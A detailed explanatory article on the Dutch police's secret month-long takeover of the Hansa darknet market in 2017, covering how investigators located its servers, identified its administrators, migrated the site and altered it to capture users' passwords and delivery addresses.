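# The secret Dutch police takeover of the Hansa darknet market in 2017

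## Darknet markets and the police operations of July 2017

Hansa was a darknet market, a website reachable only through anonymising software, where vendors sold mostly illegal goods, especially drugs, for cryptocurrency. It opened to the public in September 2015. On 20 June 2017 German police arrested the two men who ran it, and the National High Tech Crime Unit (NHTCU) of the Dutch police took over. For about a month, officers ran the market under the administrators' names while vendors and buyers kept trading, unaware of the change. On 5 July American investigators and their foreign partners closed AlphaBay, a much larger competitor, and many of its users moved to Hansa. Dutch police shut Hansa on 20 July and made the operation public the same day.

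Police had closed darknet markets before, but always through takedowns, in which they shut the site immediately and openly. At Hansa they carried out a covert takeover, secretly replacing the operators and keeping the market running. The information they could gather this way depended on how such a market handles orders.

### How an order works

A buyer first installs the software for Tor, a network that conceals the locations of visitors and hidden websites by relaying traffic through several computers. On the ordinary web, a site's operator can see every visitor's internet address (IP address), which police can often trace to a household. *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem* (Soska and Christin, 2015) explains that on Tor neither the visitor nor the site's operator can see the other's address, and an outside observer cannot see either one.

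The buyer uses Tor to reach a site that looks much like eBay and opens an account under a made-up name. *Measuring Darknet Markets*, by the Delft master's student Stinenbosch (2019), describes the next steps in an order. The buyer searches or browses by category and picks a listing, a page with a description, a price, the places the vendor ships from and to, and reviews by earlier customers. A vendor is a seller with an account and a public record of these reviews. Since nobody on the site uses a real name, buyers have little besides that record to judge a vendor by.

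The account needs a password, which a well-secured site stores only as a hash, a one-way scrambling of the password. At each login, the software scrambles what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash, so a thief who copies the database does not get the passwords themselves. But the password still reaches the server in readable form at every login, and whoever controls the server can record it then.

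After choosing a quantity and a shipping option, the buyer pays, usually in bitcoin, a digital currency that records every transfer in a public ledger under addresses instead of names. The market holds the money in escrow until buyer and vendor have settled the order. In Soska and Christin's example, Alice buys from Bob and pays Oscar, who runs the market. Oscar tells Bob that the money has arrived and that he should ship. Once Alice confirms that she has the parcel, Oscar releases the money to Bob. If Alice says nothing came and Bob insists that he sent it, Oscar settles the dispute. Markets charge for this service; AlphaBay took 2 to 4 percent of each sale, according to Jack Rhysider, who covered both markets on his podcast Darknet Diaries.

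Bob also needs a delivery address, the one detail that leads straight to Alice. Cautious buyers encrypt it with PGP, software that gives each user a public key, which anyone can use to lock a message to that user, and a private key, which the user keeps secret and needs to open it. Alice locks her address with the public key on Bob's profile, so Oscar, whose server passes the message on, cannot read it. PGP is hard for beginners to set up, so Hansa offered to do the encrypting. Buyers who accepted sent their addresses to the site in plain text for it to encrypt. *Risky Business* (van de Laarschot and van Wegberg, 2021), a later Delft study of Hansa's seized database, declined to class this feature as safe or unsafe. It protects buyers who would otherwise not encrypt, but it exposes them if police gain control of the market.

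Vendors use the same keys to prove their identity. At login, a market can encrypt a short text with the vendor's public key and ask for the contents, which only the holder of the private key can supply. Van de Laarschot and van Wegberg found that about 60 percent of Hansa's vendors had turned on this extra check. A customer can use the same test on a vendor who appears on a new market under a familiar name, so vendors can keep their reputation when they change markets. More than half of Hansa's vendors had used its function for importing ratings from other markets, and a search engine called Grams let buyers look up a vendor's public key on many markets at once.

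Physical goods go by ordinary post or courier. When the parcel arrives, Alice marks the order as complete, Oscar pays Bob, and Alice and Bob can leave feedback on each other. On Hansa the public saw only the first and last characters of a reviewer's name, with asterisks between them.

Escrow protects Alice and Bob from each other but not from Oscar. A large market holds the money for many open orders at once, and its administrators can suddenly close the site and keep everything, which users call an exit scam. The operators of Evolution, then one of the leading markets, did this in March 2015 and took about $12 million, according to Rhysider. Users can also lose their money in a police raid. When American authorities closed Silk Road, the first successful darknet market, they confiscated all the funds in escrow.

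Multisignature payment is the technical remedy. The buyer sends the bitcoin to an address that releases it only when a set number of key holders sign, typically two of the three parties. Alice and Bob can then release the money themselves if the market vanishes. Oscar can settle a dispute by signing with one of them, but he cannot take the money alone. These protections depend on the market's code working as its administrators promise. Hansa offered multisignature payment. Evolution advertised it too, but Soska and Christin report that it did not work as intended there and that hardly anyone used it.

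### Why police looked for another method

Closing markets had not shrunk the trade. Silk Road opened in February 2011 and had about 14,000 listings when American authorities arrested its operator and shut it in October 2013. Within weeks its buyers and vendors were moving to rival sites, which researchers call displacement, and by early November former administrators and vendors had opened Silk Road 2.0. Agora, another market, had more than 16,000 listings by September 2014, according to *How Cybersecurity Behaviors affect the Success of Darknet Drug Vendors* (2025). Police closed Silk Road 2.0 and several smaller markets that autumn. Silk Road 3.0 opened 35 days later, according to the European Union's drugs agency, EMCDDA (2018), and AlphaBay had opened in the meantime. By 2017 people had created an estimated 100 markets since the end of Silk Road, and about 14 of them were running, according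 to a summary of an EMCDDA report on the website drugsandalcohol.ie. Soska and Christin, who tracked 16 markets between 2013 and 2015, concluded that the overall trade withstood both takedowns and exit scams. It probably helped that vendors could take their reputations to a new market and keep their customers. Marinus Boekelo, an NHTCU investigator interviewed for WIRED's *Operation Bayonet*, called this pattern a "whack-a-mole effect". He and his colleagues hoped that secretly running a market themselves would damage trust in all the others.

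### The size of AlphaBay and Hansa

In mid-2017 a handful of markets held nearly all of the trade. A survey in *Platform Criminalism* (2017) put the largest, AlphaBay, at 60 percent of all listings, by AlphaBay's own figures, and the five largest together at almost 95 percent. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019) analysed bitcoin payments on 31 markets and also ranked AlphaBay first in both users and traded volume.

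When American authorities closed AlphaBay, it had over 250,000 listings for illegal drugs and toxic chemicals, and over 100,000 more for forged documents, malware, firearms and other goods. The usual membership figures, over 200,000 users and 40,000 vendors, are less reliable because they come from a claim by an AlphaBay staff member, as the US Drug Enforcement Administration acknowledged in its press release, *AlphaBay, The Largest Online ‘dark Market,’ Shut Down*. Europol, the EU's police agency, repeated them as fact in a statement that the blogger Dissent (2017) reprinted in full in *AlphaBay and Hansa taken down in coordinated operations*. Europol put AlphaBay's total sales since 2014 at $1 billion and called the estimate conservative.

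Europol ranked Hansa third in the world, and WIRED described it as once the largest in Europe. It grew slowly. Cuevas, Miedema and colleagues (2022) copied its public pages at intervals for *Measurement by Proxy* and found average sales of only about $2,000 a day in the first months. They counted 282 vendors in January 2016 and 1,639 in early July 2017, though such copying always misses some. According to the Dutch police account in WIRED, Hansa at its height had 3,600 dealers and more than 24,000 drug listings, and a smaller trade in fraud tools and counterfeit documents. Police said that nobody sold weapons or child pornography there, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch police take control of dark web market, monitor thousands of deals* (2017).

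Other counts of Hansa's vendors are about half of WIRED's figure of 3,600. The police reported 1,765 sellers in the previous year in their statement of 20 July 2017, which a forum user copied into the thread *Dutch Police ran dark web drug marketplace for 27 days*. Van de Laarschot and van Wegberg counted 1,733 in the seized database. They included an account only if it had made a sale or received feedback, and left out everyone who joined after 20 June 2017. WIRED's figure may include accounts that never sold anything, or vendors who came over from AlphaBay in July.

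The number of accounts also overstates the number of customers. The database held 419,323 user records, but more than 87 percent of Hansa's users had never bought or sold anything, and van de Laarschot and van Wegberg found only 50,433 active buyers. They estimated sales up to 20 June 2017 at $33 million, of which $32 million was for physical goods, mostly drugs. Cuevas and colleagues, who used a more complete table of payments and included the last month, estimated sales at $50 million, a twentieth of Europol's figure for AlphaBay.

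### From the first tip to 20 July 2017

The dates below come mainly from statements that Europol and the American authorities issued on 20 July 2017 and from WIRED's interviews with two NHTCU officers. Those officers are the only source for parts of the Hansa story, because neither the US Department of Justice nor the German federal police answered WIRED's questions.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 September 2015 | Hansa opens to the public. |
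| 2016 | Europol, with help from the security company Bitdefender, gives Dutch police a lead on Hansa. WIRED dates the start of the Dutch investigation to the autumn. |
| April 2017 | A bitcoin payment leads Dutch police to the company in Lithuania that hosts the market. |
| 1 June 2017 | US prosecutors in California file an indictment against Alexandre Cazes, a Canadian living in Thailand, as the creator and administrator of AlphaBay. |
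| 20 June 2017 | German police arrest Hansa's two administrators. Dutch police begin to move the site to servers in the Netherlands. |
| About 23 June 2017 | The move is complete and Dutch police have full control. |
| 5 July 2017 | Thai police arrest Cazes. AlphaBay goes offline, and the authorities give no explanation. |
| 12 July 2017 | Cazes dies in custody, apparently by suicide. Press reports soon link AlphaBay's disappearance to a police raid. |
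| 20 July 2017 | Dutch police close Hansa. European and American authorities announce both operations. |

Most accounts say the police controlled Hansa for 27 days, although it closed 30 days after the arrests. The difference is the time it took to move the site. The officers told WIRED that they had full control three days after the arrests, and from about 23 June to 20 July is 27 days. Cuevas and colleagues count from the arrests and give exactly a month. A few dates also vary by a day. Van de Laarschot and van Wegberg date Hansa's closure to 21 July, and *Examining the Effects of Operation Bayonet on Dream Market*, by the Dutch research institute TNO, dates AlphaBay's shutdown to 4 July.

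Sources differ on what to call the operations. Europol used "Bayonet" only for the operation that the FBI and the DEA led against AlphaBay. Rhysider explains the word as a pun on AlphaBay and "net" that also suggests a blade piercing the market. *Crypto-market enforcement* (Afilipoaie and Shortis, 2018), a policy paper on the two closures, keeps "Bayonet" for the American side and calls the Dutch side "Operation GraveSac". Few other sources follow this usage. WIRED applied "Operation Bayonet" to the Dutch investigation of Hansa, while TNO and the Delft researchers use it for both closures, which is now the common usage.

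## How investigators found the servers and identified the administrators

To take over Hansa, police had to find its servers and identify its administrators. Tor hid the servers' locations, and the administrators used pseudonyms. According to published accounts, investigators did this without breaking Tor. The administrators had made mistakes that Tor could not protect them from, and investigators were also lucky more than once.

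Nearly all the detail comes from the Dutch police. Gert Ras, the head of the NHTCU, and his colleague Marinus Boekelo gave their account to WIRED in 2018 and again at a security conference that week. *Hansa down, this is cool* (2018) reported what they said at the conference. *The Hunt for the Dark Web's Biggest Kingpin, Part 3* (2022), an excerpt from the book *Tracers in the Dark*, adds the recollections of other people on the case and differs from the earlier account in several places. American prosecutors filed a public complaint explaining how they identified AlphaBay's founder, but the accounts of Hansa cite no such court document, so outsiders cannot check most of the steps.

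### The exposed server

Tor hides a server's IP address only on connections that run through Tor. If the operators also keep a machine that answers requests from the ordinary internet, anyone who finds that machine can see its IP address and look up which hosting company owns it.

According to WIRED, Hansa's administrators left their development server exposed on the open internet. They used this separate version of the site to test new features before adding them to the live market. Researchers at a security company found the server and recorded its IP address, which led to a hosting firm's data centre in the Netherlands. *The Hunt for the Dark Web's Biggest Kingpin* instead describes the server as an older machine that the administrators had left vulnerable, though both descriptions could be true.

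Ras and Boekelo refused to name the security company, but Europol had already credited Bitdefender with helping to produce the lead. Rob Wainwright, then head of Europol, told the technology site Motherboard on the day of the announcement that Bitdefender's help was "an important, very early step", and that more technical help followed. The company has said little. Bitdefender (2017) announced that its researchers had helped compile the technical evidence. Arsene (2019) wrote in *The Underworld Economy*, a post on the company's blog, that Bitdefender had found "a potential location of the real server" and told the authorities, who still had to confirm it.

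Bitdefender has never explained how it found the address. This is the most important gap in the story because it leaves open whether Tor failed to hide the server or the administrators simply left a machine open that someone scanning the internet could have found. Motherboard asked Wainwright whether investigators had used a hacking tool, as a police agency had done the year before when it exploited a flaw in Firefox to identify visitors to a child abuse forum. He implied that a technical tool had played a part but would not elaborate. He may have meant the tricks that police later played on Hansa's users, which had nothing to do with finding the server.

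Karsten Zimmer, a German IT researcher, told a regional newspaper that he had sent Europol critical evidence after examining a company employee's computer on which Hansa was open, according to DW's *Details emerge on Germany's darknet webmasters* (2017). Neither Europol's statement nor the officers' accounts mention him.

### From one server to the others

The exposed machine was in the Netherlands, so the Dutch police could go straight to the hosting firm. They demanded access to the data centre and installed equipment that recorded all traffic to and from the server. This kind of wiretap reveals the IP address of every computer that the server contacts directly. The administrators apparently had not sent all traffic between their own machines through Tor. If they had, the police would have seen only the addresses of Tor relays.

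Accounts differ on what the police found next. In WIRED's 2018 account, the development server was exchanging data with the live market, which ran on another server in the same data centre, and with two servers in Germany. The police copied the entire drive of each. In *The Hunt for the Dark Web's Biggest Kingpin*, the wiretap led to one more Dutch server and four in Germany, and the Dutch and German police seized all six machines, none of which hosted the live market. A text file on one machine appeared to list the IP addresses of the live servers, which were also in Germany, but the administrators moved the market before the police could reach them.

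Accounts differ on whether the police copied the live server without switching it off or never had it, but Hansa could have stayed online in either case. The accounts agree that the police obtained the market's transaction records. According to *Hansa down, this is cool*, the police were also able to study how the site worked after they copied a server in October 2016, rebuilt it on their own network and learned to use the administrators' pages.

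### What the drives contained

The drives held the market's source code, its usernames and passwords, a record of every transaction, and messages between users, most of them encrypted. None of this was enough to identify the buyers and vendors, who had used made-up names and connected through Tor.

On one of the German servers, investigators found 17,000 messages from years of conversations between the two administrators on IRC, an old text chat system. The men used the names HL and RonSwanson, but in some messages they had mentioned each other's full legal names, and one had given his home address. They wrote in German, so the Dutch police needed a translator, according to Rhysider. Investigators learned more about their lives by searching social media. One was a 30-year-old in Siegen and the other a 31-year-old in Cologne.

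Tor hides where a message comes from, but it could not keep the administrators anonymous because they had put their names in messages stored on a server that police could copy.

The administrators had also left their private PGP keys on the servers. With these keys, the police could read encrypted messages to the administrators and sign messages as them. Darknet users treat such a signature as proof of identity. According to *The Hunt for the Dark Web's Biggest Kingpin*, Nils Andersen-Roed, an investigator on the Dutch police's darknet team, joked to a technical adviser to the prosecutor that they could now pose as Hansa's founders on forums. Both men had watched new markets replace the ones that police closed, and as they talked, they turned the joke into a plan to run Hansa in secret.

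### The Lul.to investigation

The plan was difficult because police would have to arrest the two administrators without letting Hansa's users or moderators find out why the men had disappeared.

The solution came by chance when the Dutch contacted their German colleagues and learned that German police were already investigating the same two men over Lul.to. The website sold pirated e-books, audiobooks, newspapers and magazines, some for only a few cents. Prosecutors in the Bavarian city of Bamberg accused the two men and a third suspect of copyright infringement. Police eventually confiscated €165,000 in bitcoin, cash and bank deposits in that case, DW reported.

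A German police investigation into the same men gave the Dutch a cover story. The Germans could arrest the administrators for book piracy without anyone having to mention Hansa. The investigation might also have spoiled the Dutch plan, for example if the Germans had arrested the men too early.

### How police lost the market

Before the two forces could act, the Hansa servers that the Dutch were watching went silent. The administrators had moved the market to a new location behind Tor. Ras and Boekelo suspected that copying the drives had alerted the administrators. *The Hunt for the Dark Web's Biggest Kingpin* attributes the move to the seizure of the servers in Germany, which would have been harder to overlook. Both explanations come from the police, and none of these accounts includes the administrators' own.

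The police still knew who the men were and where to find them. They could have asked for the arrests at once and probably found the servers afterwards through clues on the men's computers, which would have been enough for a takedown. But for a covert takeover, they wanted to start moving the site at the moment of the arrests so that users would not notice an interruption, and they had to know where the servers were before they could do that. They spent months going back through the evidence while Hansa stayed open.

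The first public reports left out this episode. *Dutch police takes down international dark web market* (NL Times, 2017) reported that the authorities first thought the site was in the Netherlands, but that it turned out to be in Lithuania. This makes it sound as if the police had been looking in the wrong country, but according to later accounts, they lost track of the market because it moved.

### How a bitcoin payment led to Lithuania

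The breakthrough came in April 2017, about six months after the police had copied the drives. The administrators had mentioned bitcoin payments in a few chat messages, and the police entered the payment addresses into Reactor, a tracing program made by Chainalysis.

Bitcoin's ledger does not show who owns an address, and one person can own thousands. Tracing programs therefore try to group addresses by owner. Suppose an administrator has 0.3 bitcoin at one address and 0.4 at another, and has to pay 0.6. His wallet software combines the two amounts in a single transaction, which it must sign with the private key of each address. Anyone reading the ledger can see that the payment came from both addresses and infer that the same person holds both keys. If one of them is later used together with a third address in another payment, the third can be attributed to him too. Van de Laarschot and van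 Wegberg, who used the tracing service Chainalysis in their study of Hansa's vendors, call this co-spending and describe it as the service's main method.

A group of addresses is still anonymous at this stage, but once analysts link one of them to a known business, they can label the whole group with that business's name. An investigator can then follow money from an unknown person's address to, say, a currency exchange. The exchange's customer records are private and don't appear in the ledger, so police have to demand them from the company.

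Investigators traced the Hansa administrators' money to BitPay, a payment processor that lets people spend cryptocurrency at ordinary businesses. (The police would not name the firm in 2018, but *The Hunt for the Dark Web's Biggest Kingpin* named it in 2022.) BitPay's records could show whom the administrators had paid, so the Dutch police sent a legal demand to its office in the Netherlands. They learned that the administrators had used BitPay to rent servers from a hosting company in Lithuania.

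Rhysider calls the firm a bitcoin exchange, but an exchange would have been much less useful. An exchange's records typically help police identify someone who is converting bitcoin into ordinary money. The Dutch police already knew who the administrators were and needed to find out who was receiving their payments.

The chat logs dated from before the market moved, but the addresses in them could still help police find the new servers. *Hansa down, this is cool* reports that the administrators paid the new hosting company from the same wallet they had used to pay the Dutch one. The addresses would have been no help if the administrators had switched to a new wallet with no link to the old one. The police were also lucky that the administrators had paid through a company, because most darknet payments go directly from one anonymous address to another, which leaves police with nobody to question.

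### How reliable such tracing is

The co-spending rule wrongly groups strangers together if they agree to pay in one joint transaction, as some privacy tools arrange. It also fails to link addresses that have the same owner but are never used together in a payment.

Müller, Elsner and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering*, tested the rule against lists of addresses that European cryptocurrency companies had reported, as the law required. The rule did well on the reported addresses alone, never mixing up two companies and finding 71 percent of the pairs of addresses that belonged to the same company. But one large company was responsible for most of that success, and the groups also contained addresses that no company had reported. When the researchers assessed the groups as a whole, precision, the share of what the rule grouped together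 that really belonged together, was only 0.36. Recall, the share of what belonged together that the rule found, was 0.44, and the rule failed almost completely for some companies.

Commercial services add their own labels and other methods to this rule, and they may do better. *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) compared Chainalysis's labels with the seized records of two darknet markets, one of them Hansa, and of BestMixer, a service for disguising the origin of bitcoin. Accuracy ranged from about 25 to 95 percent, and false positives stayed below 0.5 percent, so Chainalysis missed many of the addresses that these services used but rarely attributed an address to a service that did not own it.

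Neither study tested the link from the administrators' wallet to BitPay. A mistake there would have done limited damage, because the police used the software to decide which company to ask and then got the answer from the company's own records. Müller and colleagues are more worried about cases in which the grouping itself is the grounds for suspicion, for seizing someone's money or for a conviction.

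### Preparing in Vilnius

Dutch investigators flew to Vilnius, Lithuania, to ask the local police for help under a legal assistance treaty. Petra Haandrikman, who led the Hansa team, recalled that the Lithuanians were "literally flabbergasted" when they heard that the Dutch wanted to run the market themselves. The Lithuanians agreed to cooperate.

Once the police had located the servers, they could prepare without disturbing them. According to *Hansa down, this is cool*, a new wiretap gave them the volume of the market's traffic, the names of its four moderators and the login details for the staff's private chat service. WIRED reports that the police got the chat login later, from the administrators after their arrest. The police needed it because the moderators knew the two administrators' habits and would be the first to notice if someone else took their place.

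## How police moved the market to their own servers and ran it

By June 2017 the Dutch police knew who ran Hansa and where its servers were, but their plan would fail if anyone on the market learned of the administrators' arrests. Vendors would have withdrawn their money and moved elsewhere, leaving the police with an empty site. Users also had good reason to worry if the administrators went quiet, since silence could mean an exit scam or a police raid.

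Hansa's four moderators handled complaints and talked to the two administrators in a private chat, so they would probably have noticed the administrators' absence within a day or two. The police therefore had to arrest both men at the same moment, keep the arrests secret and start answering in their names almost immediately. They also wanted to finish the takeover before the FBI closed AlphaBay, because they hoped AlphaBay's users would move to Hansa.

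### A cover story for the arrests

The German police used the Lul.to investigation as the cover story. According to Rhysider, they recorded the arrests as a case of book piracy. Relatives or reporters who asked about the arrests would have received a true answer that left out the drug market. An invented reason would have been riskier, because defence lawyers would soon have asked for evidence of it.

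The administrators' caution helped the police. They had hidden their names from Hansa's users, so a user who heard about two book pirates in Germany had no reason to think of the market unless they knew that the same men ran both sites.

The men could still have tried to send a warning, but they were in pre-trial detention and could communicate only with their lawyers, according to the police statement copied into *Dutch Police ran dark web drug marketplace for 27 days*. Someone on the police side could also have leaked the plan. *The Hunt for the Dark Web's Biggest Kingpin, Part 3* reports that the Dutch had presented it to delegations from several countries at Europol's headquarters in May, and that they needed German and Lithuanian officers to carry it out. No warning seems to have reached Hansa's users.

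### The raids of 20 June 2017

WIRED reports that Lithuania gave its agreement under the legal assistance treaty and the Dutch sent two officers to the data centre. Haandrikman told the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2017) that her team had gained physical access to the machines.

In Germany, police timed the raids on both men's homes to catch them at their keyboards. People who run illegal sites often encrypt their hard drives, which makes the files unreadable until someone enters the password. While the owner is working, anyone who reaches the keyboard can open the files, but once he shuts the computer down, the police may never be able to read them. They also had to reach both men at once, because either man could have locked his computer with a few seconds' warning and might have been able to shut down Hansa with a few minutes' warning.

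The German officers arrested both men and seized their computers with the drives unencrypted. Rhysider says the laptops were open and unlocked, and that it is not clear how the police managed this. He guesses that they waited until both men were online and then created a disturbance to draw them away from their desks.

The Germans signalled to the Dutch, who began moving the market at once. Boekelo told WIRED that his side started as the German officers "busted in the door".

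Under questioning, the two men quickly admitted to running Hansa, according to *Hansa down, this is cool*, and gave police the login details for their accounts, including those on Tox, the chat program they used with the moderators. Tox sends messages directly between users' computers, so there was no company that police could order to provide access. Police had copied passwords from Hansa's servers in 2016, but the administrators had since moved the market and might have changed them. If the men had refused to talk, the officers would have had to rely on what they found on the open computers.

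The police could have answered the moderators from the start if they already had the chat login from their wiretap in Lithuania. Otherwise, they had to wait for the interrogations, which left both administrators silent for some hours, and hope that no moderator would find this strange.

### How two copies of Hansa ran at once

Moving a busy website is difficult because its contents change during the copying. Hansa's database held its accounts, listings, orders and messages. If the police had spent several hours copying it and then opened the copy in the Netherlands, an order placed during those hours might have been missing from the new site, along with the buyer's payment. Closing the site during the move would have prevented this, but a night offline would have set off rumours of a raid.

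The police linked the database servers in Lithuania to their own servers in the Netherlands. Haandrikman called this "clustering" and said it gave them a real-time copy. In this kind of setup, the new server first copies the whole database, then applies every later change in sequence until it has caught up. After that, an order recorded on one server appears on the other a moment later.

Next the team copied the website's code, which turns the database's contents into the pages visitors see. Two complete versions of Hansa were then running at the same time. Both had the same accounts and orders, so it made no difference to Alice which one she reached.

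Users' bookmarks would have kept working after the move, because a hidden site's address on Tor comes from a secret key stored on its server. Anyone who copies that key to another machine can run a site at the same address. Tor also hid the location of the police servers from Hansa's users, as it had earlier hidden the administrators' servers from the police.

Police had to handle the money separately, because a database can record how much bitcoin each user has, but only someone with the wallet's private keys can spend it. Boekelo said that his team copied the "coin service", presumably the program that handled deposits and withdrawals, then set up a new bitcoin wallet and linked it to Hansa's database. Users would have noticed a mistake in this step very quickly, because a vendor who cannot withdraw his earnings is likely to suspect an exit scam.

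The officers' accounts of the move differ slightly. Haandrikman said that the site "didn't really go offline", while Boekelo said it was down for three minutes. Anyone who tried to log in then could easily have blamed Tor. Boekelo said the work took three days of 16-hour shifts. By the end, according to WIRED, neither the users nor the moderators appeared to have noticed.

A crash at AlphaBay two weeks later shows how easily the move could have gone wrong. On 5 July, a team in Lithuania was copying AlphaBay's server while police in Bangkok prepared to arrest Cazes, its founder. The team accidentally crashed the server before it finished copying, according to *The Hunt for the Dark Web’s Biggest Kingpin, Part 5*. Cazes began messaging his hosting company about the outage, and the police had to rush the arrest. The server restarted in an encrypted state, and investigators needed months to get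 into it. The police could accept this because they planned to close AlphaBay anyway. At Hansa, a crash that locked them out of the server would probably have ended the covert takeover on its first day.

### How officers played the two administrators

The officers could log in as the administrators with the passwords, but they also had to write like them. They had the 17,000 messages the two men had exchanged and logs of the men's conversations with moderators and users. Officers could learn from these how each man phrased things, which decisions he usually made and how he treated his staff. Boekelo and Ras told WIRED that their people had studied the logs long enough to be convincing.

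A team of officers took turns in the two roles. This spread the work, but the officers had to stay consistent with one another. An officer coming on shift had to know what a colleague had promised a vendor the night before and keep up the same tone. A moderator might have become suspicious if his boss gave him contradictory instructions or seemed to be online at all hours.

If a suspicious user had asked for a PGP signature, the officers could have produced one using the private keys they had copied in 2016, unless the two administrators had since replaced them. The officers would have found it much harder to answer a question about something the two men had discussed outside the logged chats.

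The four moderators kept working, believing they still reported to their usual bosses. By keeping them, the police avoided a conspicuous change of staff and had experienced people to handle routine complaints. But the police also had to spend a month deceiving the people most likely to recognise an impostor.

### Settling disputes between dealers and their customers

Buyers placed roughly 1,000 orders a day. If a buyer complained that a parcel had not arrived, a moderator usually heard the case first. Disputes moderators had no authority to settle went to the administrators, whose control panel listed them. A police officer then had to decide, for example, whether a dealer who insisted he had posted the cocaine should receive the buyer's money.

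A Rotterdam court later described the officers' work in more detail when it convicted a Hansa vendor in July 2019. *Opsporing en bestrijding van online drugsmarkten* (Oerlemans and Van Wegberg, 2019), an article in a Dutch criminal law journal, summarises the judgment. The officers took over the servers and acted as administrators. They also answered buyers' requests, joined in the message traffic, kept up contacts, made several test purchases, admitted new vendors and offered a discount. The court ruled that the takeover and the officers' work as administrators fell under the police's legal power of infiltration.

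On the day they closed Hansa, the Dutch authorities stressed that they had acted as the market's administrator and not as a buyer or seller of drugs, according to the Dutch website Security Management. This seems to conflict with the test purchases, but the authorities may have meant only the officers who were posing as the two administrators.

Ras told WIRED that under police management "the quality really went up" and that everyone was very satisfied with the service. WIRED gives no figures for this, and Ras was judging his own team. But the claim is plausible, because two men who also ran a book piracy site had been doing the job, and a team of officers working in shifts could settle disputes faster. There is also a little evidence from users. When the police later paused new registrations, many people complained, but Haandrikman said members of the Hansa community defended the decision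 on social media.

Any change, including better service, could have made somebody suspicious. Users probably had less reason to look into this change, since it got their disputes settled sooner.

### The staff and skills behind the operation

The police needed people who could link databases and move a live website, others who could handle bitcoin, and officers who could stay in character for weeks. Some also had to read orders as they came in. Haandrikman said her team looked for large amounts of drugs going to one place so it could alert police in other countries. The NHTCU shared the work with the Dutch police's darknet team and the public prosecution service.

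In The Record's *The 'game-changing' attitude behind a very creative dark web takedown*, Matthijs van Amelsfort, who headed the NHTCU five years later, said the unit recruits technical specialists and pairs them with traditional detectives. He finds it much easier to teach a technician some policing than to teach a traditional police officer everything about cybercrime. The technicians train for three months and then have police powers for cybercrime only. Managers give a team its goal and let it decide how to get there.

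He was describing the unit in general, and some of its habits may date from after 2017. Still, this way of working would suit a covert takeover, in which an officer may have to reply to a worried vendor before a superior can approve the wording. It is also hard to maintain. Van Amelsfort said the hardest part of his job was dealing with police rules on matters such as training and pay, and that some specialists leave for private companies after five or six years.

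### Who decided to ban fentanyl

While the police ran Hansa, its administrators banned fentanyl, an extremely potent synthetic opioid that has caused many fatal overdoses. Vendors could still sell everything else that Hansa had allowed.

WIRED presents the ban as a police decision. However, on the day the market closed, Haandrikman told KrebsOnSecurity that a moderator had started a discussion about fentanyl, that the police "obviously also had our own opinion about it", and that the two sides had agreed on a ban after a good dialogue. Many users supported it. "But we didn't instigate that discussion," she added.

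Both versions can be true. A moderator could propose a ban, but the police controlled the administrators' accounts and made the final decision. Haandrikman's version is more detailed, and she gave it within days of the decision, while WIRED's article appeared eight months later and mentions the ban in only one sentence. But she had a reason to play down the police's part, since they were supposed to keep running the market as they had found it.

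The ban on fentanyl came late in the operation. In a question to Haandrikman on 20 July, KrebsOnSecurity said the administrators had decided on it only a few days earlier. A reader commenting on a separate KrebsOnSecurity (2017) article pointed to a New York Times report on the ban dated 18 July. If the decision was as recent as this suggests, vendors could sell fentanyl for most of the time the police ran the market.

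AlphaBay's closure may have prompted the discussion. According to US Justice Department figures quoted by KrebsOnSecurity, 122 vendors were advertising fentanyl on AlphaBay earlier in 2017. Some of them may have been among those who moved to Hansa in July.

The moderator's part in the decision also protected the operation. If the administrators had banned a profitable drug without discussion, users might have wondered who was running the site. Because a staff member had suggested the ban and many users approved of it, the police could remove the most dangerous product on the market while still posing as the administrators.

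## Changes to the site that exposed its users

Running Hansa let the police see every account and order, but not who most of the users were. The site's software hid much of that information even from its administrators by hashing passwords, offering to encrypt messages and removing hidden data from photos. The police had the market's source code, which, as Afilipoaie and Shortis point out, let them modify the site to collect more. They changed the password, message and photo features so that the server saved a copy of the data before hashing, encrypting or removing it. The features still worked, so users noticed nothing.

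### Passwords

Hansa normally stored only a hash of each password. Anyone with the database could hash millions of guesses and look for a match, but this rarely works against long or unusual passwords. The police rewrote the code so that the server recorded each password as the user typed it. Van de Laarschot and van Wegberg confirm that the seized database contained readable passwords. They were saved in the connection log, which covered everyone who logged in during the market's last month, including 1,081 of the 1,733 vendors in their study.

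The police already controlled every account on Hansa, but these passwords could give them access to accounts elsewhere, because people reuse passwords and vendors often trade under the same name on several markets. Ronnie Tokazowski, an analyst at the security company Flashpoint, told KrebsOnSecurity (2017) that the authorities had mentioned using several thousand passwords from AlphaBay and Hansa to get into vendors' accounts on other sites. Wainwright, the head of Europol, said more generally that investigators had the usernames and passwords of thousands of buyers and sellers and were following them up.

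The server recorded whatever password a user typed, so a strong password gave no protection. Only users who did not log in after the change kept their passwords secret. Users who logged in but had a different password for every site lost only their Hansa password. Vendors who had turned on the PGP login check at another market were also protected there, because a password alone could not open the account.

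### Messages and delivery addresses

According to Reason's *Five Lessons from the Hansa and AlphaBay Busts*, buyers could send a vendor their address in plain text, tick a box to have the site encrypt it, or encrypt it themselves with PGP. The police altered the site's encryption feature so that it saved the full text of a message before encrypting it. WIRED reports that in many cases this gave them the buyer's home address.

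Suppose Alice orders from Bob after the change. She types her name and address into the order form and ticks the box to encrypt them. Tor hides where she is connecting from, but the server receives her text unencrypted. It saves a copy for the police, encrypts the text with Bob's public key and sends it to him. Bob decrypts it with his private key and posts the parcel. Neither Alice nor Bob sees anything unusual, but the police now have her address and a record of what she bought.

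The police could not read a buyer's address if the buyer had encrypted it with the vendor's public key, using a PGP program on their own computer, before pasting it into the order form. The server then received only the encrypted text. The police could still see what the buyer's account had ordered, when and at what price, and they had the buyer's password.

Carol still had to trust Bob and the site. Anyone who later obtained Bob's private key could read every message encrypted with his public key, including hers. The police could also have replaced the public key on Bob's profile with their own, read the messages and re-encrypted them for Bob. WIRED mentions no such substitution, and Carol could have caught it by comparing the key with the one Bob used on other markets.

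The police also tried to get delivery details from vendors. According to *Hansa down, this is cool*, they added boxes to the site for tracking numbers, shipping addresses and other information, and advised sellers to keep them up to date. A drug squad used the entries to intercept parcels, and other European forces also received the information. The boxes revealed nothing unless the vendor filled them in, but if he did, the buyer's own encryption did not protect her.

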